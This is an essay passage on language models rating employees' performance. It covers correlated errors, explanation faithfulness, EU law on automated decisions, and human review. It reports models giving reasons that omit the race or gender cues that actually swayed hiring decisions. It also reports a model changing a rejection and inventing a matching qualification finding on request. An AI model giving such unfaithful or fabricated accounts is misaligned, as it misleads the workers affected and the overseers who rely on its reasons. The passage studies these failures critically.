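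A high rating for machine-written text can therefore be partly deserved and partly inflated. If two employees did equally good work and only one used AI for the self-review, that employee might get a higher rating because the text is clearer, and an even higher one because the rater favours the style of machine-written text.

How closely a language model's ratings match human ratings might also depend on which AI assistant people used. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people completed tasks with different AI models, and a language model rated the results. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.48 for work done with Claude models, but only 0.18 for work done with GPT models. With only 54 submissions per task, this difference could be due to chance.

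No published study appears to have measured how workers change their behaviour once a language model rates them. Teachers can influence a value-added score only through their students' tests, but employees often write the text that a language model rates, so they have more opportunity to influence their scores. If a rubric rewards agents for acknowledging a customer's frustration, an agent can paste "I understand how frustrating this must be" into every reply. The score may rise without any benefit to customers, and if every agent does the same, that part of the rubric no longer distinguishes good agents from bad ones. An accuracy test done before agents learned this would then be out of date.

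### One error across a whole workforce

Suppose 50 managers rate a company's 1,000 employees. Some managers are too strict and others too lenient, so their errors partly cancel out across the company, and an employee with an unfair manager may be able to change teams. Now suppose one model rates everybody and treats the plain style of some non-native English speakers as a lack of care. It will mark down everyone who writes that way, whichever team they join. If other employers use the same model, it may mark them down in their next job too.

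When a second model is used to check a rating, it often makes the same mistake as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a different kind of AI model that chooses from a list of permitted answers without writing any text. The models judged material that people had already judged, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. When Jev was most confident but wrong, 96 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the errors had been independent. The paper also cites a study of more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

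A formula shows how much this limits the value of averaging. If each of *m* models has an error variance of *V*, and the correlation between any two models' errors is *c*, then:

variance of the average error = *V* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*m*)

Averaging the ratings of five models reduces the typical error by about 55 percent if their errors are independent, but by only about 8 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Running the same model repeatedly is no better at reducing bias. Sunkavalli found that repeated runs made the essay marks more stable but not more accurate.

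Large random swings in teacher ratings harmed many people, but they also made the errors visible. Sheri Lederman won her case partly because the state could not explain such a swing. A worker whom a model underrates by the same amount every year has no swing to cite as evidence.

### How an employer could find its error rate

No one knows how often language-model ratings misclassify workers in actual workplaces. Value-added researchers could estimate that rate for teacher ratings because they had formulas and years of scores. But employers have an advantage over those researchers, because experienced people can often judge from the work itself whether a rating was right.

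The employer would first need a random sample of staff that includes people with good ratings. Managers who check only the lowest-rated employees may find some who deserved better, but they won't find weak workers whom the model rated too highly. At least two trained reviewers should rate each person independently, without seeing the model's rating. They need fuller records than the model had, or they would miss mistakes like the one in the support agent's first draft review.

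The more the reviewers agree with each other, the more the employer can trust them as a benchmark. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that matching human judgements proves little if those judgements are inconsistent. They also found that studies using the same human ratings gave their models different definitions of "fluency", and one gave none.

Suppose the sample has 400 employees, and the reviewers and the model classify them as follows.

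| | Reviewers: adequate | Reviewers: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Model: adequate | 342 | 8 |
| Model: inadequate | 38 | 12 |

The model's labels match the reviewers' for 354 people, or 88.5 percent, which a supplier could advertise as high accuracy. But kappa is only about 0.29, because most people are adequate and the labels would often match by chance. The model labels 10 percent of the adequate workers inadequate and misses 40 percent of the inadequate ones. Of the 50 people it labels inadequate, 38, or about three in four, are adequate.

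Even 400 people are not enough to measure everything well. The margin of error is about 3 points for the 10 percent figure but more than 20 points for the 40 percent figure, because the second comes from only 20 people. A small company could not run such a study alone. A supplier could combine data from many customers, but would have to report the results separately for different jobs and groups of workers.

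The employer would also have to rerun some files with only the names, the order or the model version changed. Using a fixed set of files would help the employer notice when an update makes the ratings stricter. In Sunkavalli's tests, re-marking 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100.

Agreement with reviewers doesn't prove that a rating measures good work, because the reviewers may share the model's mistakes. A stronger test would assign work at random, as experiments have done with teachers and classes. A call centre could do this more easily than a school, by sending calls to agents at random for a few weeks and counting how many customers called again about the same problem. If customers of highly rated agents called again at least as often as other customers, the ratings would be a poor measure of how well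 agents solve problems, however consistent they were.

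## What an explanation from a language model tells the worker

SAS could in principle have recalculated any Houston teacher's score, but it kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't check the number they got. A worker rated by a language model may instead get several paragraphs of reasons. For the customer support agent described earlier, those reasons might include two late handovers in December. The handovers happened, but they may not have affected the rating.

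A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates its rating, one likely piece of text after another. Nothing guarantees that the reasons are faithful, meaning that they state what produced the rating. An unfaithful explanation can be worse for the worker than no explanation. For example, a customer service agent who is told that handovers lowered the rating may use an appeal to dispute that, when the actual cause was how the model treated refund disputes.

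Managers also give reasons that aren't the real ones. But anyone with access to the model can rerun it on the same file with one fact changed, as often as they like, whereas a manager can't forget the file and judge it afresh.

### How researchers test an explanation

Researchers give a model a file and record the model's rating and reasons. They then change one fact, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the rating changes, and the change isn't due to chance, the fact influenced the rating. They then check whether the model's reasons mentioned that fact.

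*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. In its example, a model must say who is more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man with a compassionate personality or a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people. If swapping only the applicants' sexes changed the answer, an explanation that mentioned only their personalities would be incomplete.

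| | The reasons mention the fact | The reasons don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the fact changes the rating | No sign of a problem | Incomplete |
| Changing the fact doesn't change the rating | Possibly unsound | No sign of a problem |

Showing that an explanation is unsound is harder than showing that it is incomplete. Suppose a model gives a rating of 2 to anyone with a late handover or a satisfaction score below 4. The support agent has both, so removing the late handovers wouldn't change the rating, even though they alone would have produced it.

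### Hiring decisions that depended on the name

The clearest results come from experiments that test hiring models for bias by swapping the names on résumés. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which applicants to interview, using real résumés with names that suggested different races and genders. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

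With a simple prompt, these instructions almost eliminated the differences between groups. The differences returned when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for keywords and also had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any reference to race or gender. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had extra training in reasoning before it answers. Its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender for 63 résumés, but its written reasoning contained no reference to race or gender for any of them.

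Sixty-three cases is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out frequent disclosure. If the model mentioned race or gender in 5 percent of such cases, the chance of finding no mention in 63 would be about 4 percent. A few of the decisions might have changed anyway because the model's answers varied from run to run, and in those cases the stated reasons left nothing out. But random variation can't explain the whole result, because it wouldn't consistently favour the same groups. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for the newest ones.

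Asking for reasons can also change the decision. When Karvonen and Marks added details about Meta to the prompt and asked for only a yes or no, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percent. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also required a top-10-percent candidate. An employer that asks only for a score, and requests reasons only if the worker complains, may therefore get reasons for a rating the model would not have given if it had reasoned first.

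A language model can also change its reasons on request. In one example from *Can AI Judge You?*, an employee of the hiring company asked a model to change a rejection to a place on the shortlist. The model did so, changed its finding on the required qualifications from "not met" to "met", and supplied a matching explanation, although the résumé had not changed. A manager who wanted to give someone a low rating could presumably get supporting reasons just as easily.

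Even when two people get the same decision, one may get a more useful explanation. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of two equally qualified applicants, one with a stereotypically White male name and one with a Black female name. The model rejects both. It recommends that the employer reconsider one of them after a particular gap is addressed, but its explanation for the other is only that they don't appear to meet the requirements, which gives that applicant nothing specific to correct or dispute.

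### Supplying the missing fact

The stated reason for a rejection is often that something is missing, such as experience with a certain kind of software. Another test is therefore to add the missing fact and see whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small, freely available models. The "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions, mostly about people and films, rather than job applicants.

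In one case, Llama 3.1 8B's stated reason for rejecting a film was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original answer, so the stated reason seems to have affected its choice here.

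The results were mixed. In one run with three models and 387 questions, when only one of the two added sentences made a model switch, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. Rastogi didn't find a clear effect with three other models, or when the original three had six options instead of four. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had criticised than to one the model hadn't mentioned. Some of the switching was therefore unrelated to the reason the model had given.

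About 32 percent of the specific complaints were plainly wrong, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A worker could catch such mistakes by reading the same records the model was given. When Rastogi's prompt asked what was missing from a rejected option, the models' answers included something specific for 72.5 percent of the questions, compared with 20.8 percent when the models explained their choice without that prompt. The prompted answers were no more accurate. A detailed criticism in a worker's review may therefore be there only because the prompt asked for one.

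*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues, more favourably, that a model's explanations help predict how it will behave. In a test of this, a predictor reads the model's answer and explanation, then guesses how the model will answer an altered version of the question. If the explanations make the guesses more accurate, they contain information about how the model decides.

But an explanation can mislead the predictor. In one example from the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and cited occupation as the main reason. When the person's race changed from White to Black and their marital status from never married to divorced, the model reversed its answer, although the occupation was the same. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, the example doesn't show which one caused the reversal.

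These findings are compatible because explanations can improve predictions over thousands of cases and still omit the deciding factor in one of them. They are therefore useful to an employer that wants to know roughly what its software rewards, but they are weak evidence of why a particular worker got a 2.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to find out what a model is doing from its internal calculations instead of the text it writes. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference to find a "direction" in the model associated with race. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they adjusted its activations with this formula:

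*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction, *v* · *u* is the activation's position along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 1 and 3, then *b* is 2, and an activation at 2.8 moves to 2. The rest of the activation stays the same.

This reduced the racial and gender gaps to less than 2.5 percent in every test, and usually to less than 1 percent. It also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group from a college such as Morehouse, most of whose students are Black. It lowered scores on a general test of knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

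Removing the information about race and gender removed most of the effect, which is much better evidence of what caused the gaps than the reasons the models gave. But the method works only for factors that someone already suspects, so it can't produce a list of everything that lowered one worker's rating. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have. Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the open models in their study, not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

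### What an employer could give the worker

Most workers will therefore have to rely on evidence from outside the model. An employer could provide several kinds, and each can reveal different errors.

| What the worker gets | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The records used | Missing work, wrong figures or another person's mistakes | How much each record counted |
| The prompt and rubric | A standard that doesn't fit the job | Whether the model followed the instructions |
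| The model version, settings and full output | An unannounced update, or software that recorded the wrong score | Whether this version rates people well |
| A rerun with nothing changed | A rating that depended on chance | An error the model makes every time |
| A rerun with one fact corrected | Whether a mistake affected the rating | Influences nobody thought to test |
| The model's stated reasons | False statements about the work | What produced the rating |

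The records would probably help the support agent most. They would show that the model was given only the yearly totals, not the figures for each type of ticket. The prompt might also contain no instruction to allow for difficult cases. The agent could find both problems without technical knowledge.

The full output matters because software often has to extract a score from the model's text, and it can extract the wrong one. In 17.1 percent of the responses that could be checked, one of Rastogi's early programs recorded the option the model had just rejected as the one it had chosen. A performance system with a similar fault could record a 2 from a sentence explaining why the agent did not deserve a 2.

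Rerunning the model is the most direct test, but one rerun is rarely enough. Suppose that, for this agent's file, the model gives a 3 in 60 percent of runs and a 4 in the other 40 percent. Two runs on the same file will then give different ratings 48 percent of the time. If the employer corrects a fact, runs the model once and gets a 4 instead of a 3, the correction may not be the cause. If the employer runs the original and corrected files 100 times each, the difference in the share of 4s will have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the employer could probably detect the effect of a correction that raised that share from 40 to 60 percent.

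Reading the model's probabilities for each score would be quicker but may give a different answer. In Rastogi's film example, adding the missing fact changed the model's written choice, but in a separate one-letter test, the model's probability for that option rose only from 5.5 to 7.9 percent. The irrelevant sentence, which didn't change the written choice, raised it to 8.9 percent. The employer should test the same kind of output that it used for the rating.

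The worker also has to trust whoever does the rerun. An employer could do several and report only a favourable result, so ideally a union or an outside expert would do the rerun, or at least see all the results.

### Why an old rating may be impossible to repeat

Language models can be highly repeatable under the right conditions. Rastogi set the models to always choose the most likely next piece of text, and they repeated their choice in all 1,264 cases when asked again with nothing changed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of hiring, set the "temperature" (how much randomness the software adds) to zero and found minimal variation between runs in small-scale checks.

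Both studies repeated their runs under conditions they controlled. A worker who appeals months later may face several obstacles:

- **Settings.** If the employer didn't record the temperature, a rerun may be more or less random than the original.
- **Formatting.** Rastogi first put the instruction for the one-letter test in a separate message and later moved it into the existing one. For one model, this changed more than a third of the probabilities by about a factor of ten.
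- **Updates.** A new version may be stricter or more lenient, as the essay-marking tests showed with two versions of Claude Sonnet.
- **Withdrawal.** If the supplier no longer offers the model, nobody outside the company can run it.

An employer can solve the first two problems by saving the exact prompt, the settings, the records and any summaries the software made. It can't solve the other two by itself if it uses a supplier's model over the internet. It could run each worker's file through the model several times when it makes the rating and save all the results, which would show how much the rating depended on chance. But if the worker later found a mistake in the records, it would be too late to test whether the mistake had affected the rating. An employer that runs an open model on its own computers can keep a copy of the model for as long as appeals are possible.

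An employer that saves only the final score leaves its workers in much the same position as the air traffic controllers in *Banks*, who could not have their samples retested because the laboratory had thrown them away.

### The European right to an explanation

European Union law gives workers some of this information whether their employer is public or private. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it is processing about them. A rated worker's copy should include the rating and much of the material given to the model. The GDPR explicitly counts automated evaluation of someone's performance at work as "profiling".

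Article 15 also provides a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, mainly those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic dismissal.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. But Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and cited trade secrecy as a reason not to disclose more.

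A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true.

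The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement, but the complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

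The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. An employer that only forwarded a model's stated reasons would have difficulty showing that they met this standard, though the Court wasn't considering language models. Rerunning the model with one fact changed fits the Court's suggestion much better. It could show, for example, that the agent would have received a 4 if the model had seen the figures for each type of ticket. Asking the model what would have changed its rating is not a substitute, because its answer might also be unfaithful.

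The ruling also makes it harder for an employer to satisfy the law by publishing everything. If an employer gave a worker all the billions of numbers that make up a language model, the worker would still have no explanation. With the full EVAAS equations and data, a Houston teacher's expert could at least have recalculated a score.

Many workers may fall outside this part of Article 15, because a manager usually approves the rating. But human involvement doesn't always exempt a decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. That reasoning could cover a manager who almost always adopts the software's rating, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* didn't settle the question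 for employers.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a person takes part. *Article 86*, whose current text is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

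Article 86 therefore differs from the GDPR in what an employer must explain. The employer would have to explain what part the rating played in a decision, such as refusing to promote someone, even if a manager made the final choice. It wouldn't necessarily have to explain how the model arrived at the rating.

It is unclear whether workers can use this right in December 2026. The AI Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. For standalone systems, including those used for performance evaluation, these rules now start on December 2, 2027. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives no later date for it, so on a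 literal reading the right has existed since August.

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. An employer could therefore argue that no rating tool is legally high-risk until December 2027. A worker could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in an annex, and that the list already exists.

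Another amended provision could delay the right further. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operators only after the system's design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer that introduces a rating tool in 2026 might therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't cover it even in 2028. That argument could depend on whether a new version of the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

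According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), employers in Spain must already give employees' representatives information about their algorithms. In Portugal, employers must give it to both the representatives and each affected employee.

### Who gets to see the secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected this rule for fixing the outcome of every case in advance. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

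In the Houston case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas instead favoured overturning the policy and leaving the trade secrets intact. That would protect a teacher from losing a job over a score that can't be checked, but it wouldn't tell the teacher whether the score was right. Under the European approach, the company can keep using the score, and the person may learn something about it. Unlike the Houston reasoning, the European approach also applies to private companies.

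The Court of Justice applied the same solution to other people's personal data, which matters for any rating that compares colleagues. To check the average of 1,200 tickets per colleague, the support agent might need everyone else's records, much as a Houston teacher would have needed the test scores of other teachers' students. Under the European rule, an authority or court could review those records and decide what to disclose, so the agent wouldn't have to choose between seeing all of them and accepting the average on trust.

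This process can be slow. The Austrian court made its final decision in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice explained what she was entitled to know. A worker would usually need the explanation within a few weeks, before the deadline to appeal.

The authority also needs enough expertise to use what it receives. Jesse Rothstein couldn't reproduce the Houston scores even with access to some of the code. An official would learn almost nothing from reading a language model's internal numbers, and would learn from the secret prompt only what someone had told the model to do. The official would learn more by running the model on the worker's file, first unchanged and then with a name or a disputed fact altered.

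## Whether a human reviewer corrects the rating

An employer can admit that its ratings are noisy and its explanations unreliable, and still argue that this matters little because a person makes the final decision. Houston argued this about its teachers. Citi takes a similar position when it says managers remain fully responsible for the reviews its software drafts. The argument depends on reviewers changing wrong ratings without changing too many right ones.

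### The "one factor" defence in Houston

In *Banks*, the drug-test case, the laboratory results had decided the outcome. Houston told the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas that its EVAAS scores were different because a low score was only "one factor the hearing officer might or might not consider". Judge Smith replied that it "beggars belief" that any hearing officer would, or could, freely disregard the score. District policy defined an ineffective teacher by that score and aimed to remove most of the teachers identified this way, so an officer who set the score aside would have been rejecting the district's own definition.

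Smith inferred this from the district's policies, not from a record of hearings. None of the 12 union members whose cases he described went through termination proceedings, so their cases don't show how a hearing officer would treat a score. The defence is also limited, since a hearing can't correct a rating if the teacher has already left because of it.

### When observation ratings follow the score

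No trial resolved the dispute over "alignment", the alleged Houston policy of making supervisors match their ratings of classroom practice to EVAAS scores. How many ratings supervisors changed, if any, is therefore unknown.

An observation can check a score because the observer's mistakes have different causes from the model's. Suppose 100 of a district's 1,000 teachers are weak. The model gives low scores to half of the weak teachers and 5 percent of the others, or 50 weak teachers and 45 adequate ones. An independent observer gives low ratings to 60 percent of weak teachers and 10 percent of the others. If the observer's errors are unrelated to the model's, the observer will confirm the low scores of about 30 of the 50 weak teachers but only 4 or 5 of the 45 adequate ones.

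| Evidence about a teacher | Chance that the teacher is weak |
|---|---|
| Low score alone | 53% |
| Low score and low independent observation | 87% |
| Low score and good independent observation | 33% |
| Low score and low observation, when half of observers copy the score | 62% |
| Low score and low observation, when all observers copy the score | 53% |

If every observer copies the score, the observation adds no information, although the teacher's file appears to contain two pieces of evidence. Copying hurts adequate teachers most. Independent observers would have given good ratings to about 40 of the 45 adequate teachers with low scores, but observers who copy the score give good ratings to none of them.

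Alignment also makes the official weights misleading. In 2014–15, student performance counted for 30 percent of a Houston appraisal and instructional practice for 50 percent. If a principal moved the practice rating halfway towards the student performance rating, the real weight of student performance would be 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 55 percent.

A low score can be a good reason for a principal to visit the class again, and the second visit may reveal something the first one missed. A principal who changes the rating for that reason isn't just copying the score. But if the principal lowers the rating without another visit, the only new evidence is the score. Similarly, if a manager reads a language model's draft, finds it plausible and gives the rating it implies, the only new evidence is the draft.

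### How closely people follow the advice

The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that human review "is not a cost-free oracle". Most of the relevant experiments are about hiring, where researchers can give many people the same files and vary only the advice.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers controlled how racially biased the simulated AI's recommendations were. According to the University of Washington (2025), participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was biased, they followed its recommendations, whether it favoured white or non-white candidates. When the bias was severe, they chose the candidates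 it favoured about 90 percent of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. HCAMag also cites survey data in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicant without human review.

Because the candidates were equally qualified, following the AI in any one case did not mean choosing a worse candidate. The bias became visible only across many choices. A manager who reviews files one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them and still approve a biased set of ratings.

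Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found much less obedience. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of real people who had already completed a task, and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. In the hiring version, the task was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, and the professionals earned more if the people they chose had solved more. The study used two AIs, neither of them a language model, to grade these people. About a third of the professionals decided without seeing grades, another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

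Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. Yet the advice changed whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a preference for men with the generic, discriminatory one. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which they were using. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

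The difference between 90 and 55 percent probably reflects the different choices people faced. Wilson's participants had little reason to prefer either candidate, so the recommendation could break the tie. Gaudeul's professionals saw each applicant's age, income, education and interview score, and had views about what mattered. People may therefore resist advice more when they have other information, but that doesn't mean they resist it when it is wrong.

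*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of a real recruitment platform, is more favourable to human judgement. It compared recruiters searching a database of CVs by hand, an AI matching candidates to jobs, and the two combined. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. The study compared gender bias, so it doesn't show that the recruiters also found better candidates.

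### When overriding a rating makes it more accurate

Suppose every worker is either adequate or inadequate, and a model labels a share *a* of them correctly. A reviewer reverses a share *w* of the wrong labels and a share *r* of the right ones. Then:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

Review improves accuracy only if *w*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy and *w* and *r* are the shares of wrong and right ratings that the reviewer reverses. If the model is right 85 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than about 5.7 times as likely to reverse a wrong rating as a right one. A reviewer who reverses 30 percent of the wrong ratings and 10 percent of the right ones will, in 1,000 ratings, correct 45 mistakes and introduce 85. Accuracy falls from 85 to 81 percent, even though the reviewer can tell right ratings from wrong ones better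 than chance.

Real reviewers often fail this test. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and on average those with an AI earned no more than those without one. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms that used job tests to screen applicants. Where managers made more exceptions to the test results, the people they hired did worse on average. This was a correlation, and managers may have made more exceptions where good applicants were scarce. The review cautions against concluding that less human discretion is always better.

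Human judgement alone can also be worse than a model's. In the typing experiment described earlier, GPT-5-mini's ratings were closer to workers' true performance than the ratings of people who had the same information, and people became more generous when a bonus was at stake. The hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025) suggest that a person can do better with a model's help. When recruiters saw an AI-written report of an interview, the candidates they picked were more likely to pass a final interview than those picked by recruiters who had only résumés. The final interviewers did not know how the candidates had been selected. Unlike a bare score, the report gave recruiters new information about the candidate. The researchers think such reports may be especially useful for junior technical jobs, where recruiters can learn little from résumés.

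Review is also much more likely to help if it concentrates on low ratings. In the earlier example of a company with 400 employees, the model was right about 88.5 percent of them, but only 12 of the 50 people it labelled inadequate were inadequate. Among those 50, *a*/(1 − *a*) is 12/38, or about 0.32, so even a reviewer who reversed labels at random would raise accuracy. A reviewer who reversed half of the wrong labels and a quarter of the right ones would clear 19 adequate workers and 3 inadequate ones. The reviewer would still miss the 8 inadequate workers whom the model had rated adequate, but nobody would lose a job because of those mistakes.

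### Seeing the score before forming a view

A reviewer who sees the score first may start from it and adjust too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a manager would have given an employee a 4 without help but sees that the model gave a 2. If the manager gives the model's rating a weight of 60 percent, the manager's rating is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. If the employer then averages this with the model's 2, believing it is combining two opinions, the final rating is 2.4, which gives the model a weight of 80 percent.

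*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* adds that showing reviewers the model's reasons can make unsupported reasons look authoritative. It recommends experiments that compare people working alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who also see reasons linked to evidence. Researchers should also check whether reviewers defer to the model more for some groups of candidates than for others.

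In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers classified an image, then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, and could change their answer. Because the researchers had each worker's first choice, they could see whether the advice changed a particular decision and count exactly how often people adopted the advice. A comparison with a control group that worked without AI would have shown only how much the advice changed decisions on average.

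An employer could have managers record their own appraisal ratings before they see the model's. If a manager sees 100 model ratings first and approves 90, the employer can't tell whether the manager checked them or just clicked "accept". But if the manager rates all 100 people first, agrees with the model on 70, and then changes 20 of the other 30 ratings to match it, the employer knows that the manager switched to the model's rating in two-thirds of the disagreements and can look at those 20 cases.

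This takes more of the manager's time, since they can't start with a draft. It may also lead some managers to stick to a bad first rating, because changing it on record could make them look unsure. *Barriers to AI Adoption* points out that employees care how others see them, because this can affect promotions and layoffs.

### When European law counts a person's involvement as real

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person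 must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under EU guidelines quoted in Dutch lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account, but the person's involvement must not be merely symbolic. If symbolic involvement were enough, an employer could avoid the prohibition in Article 22 by having someone approve every rating without reading it.

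A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but would not reveal the weights. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions, which was the "one factor" defence made by the supplier of the score instead of its user.

The Court of Justice rejected this argument. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the bank couldn't explain a score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. The same gap existed in Houston, where the district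 had the power to dismiss teachers and SAS had the algorithm.

The reasoning fits an outside supplier whose ratings managers almost always adopt. It fits less neatly when an employer runs its own model, because the employer then both makes the decision and holds the information. The dispute would more likely be about whether managers really reviewed the ratings. The CJEU did not set an approval rate above which a score counts as the decision, so an employer whose managers change one rating in ten can't be sure whether its model's ratings count as decisions.

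In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for fraud. Uber said that two members of its risk team then made the decision, and that its protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

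This met the guidelines on paper, but the court wanted evidence of what the team had actually done. Uber could not show that the team's work in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court held that the decisions about three drivers were solely automated and therefore breached Article 22. The fourth driver had a personal interview before the deactivation, which made it plausible that a person had really been involved. An interview is better evidence than a written protocol, although it doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change the outcome.

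In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the company's largest penalty under Article 22, for deactivating drivers without human review between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention". Some of these drivers lost access to the app because of low customer ratings, which makes the case unusually close to automated performance evaluation. Uber disputes the finding. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the practices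 at issue and appealed.

An American private employer ordinarily doesn't have to show that anyone reviewed a rating before dismissing an at-will worker. If the employer says that a person made the decision, the worker usually can't find out what that person did.

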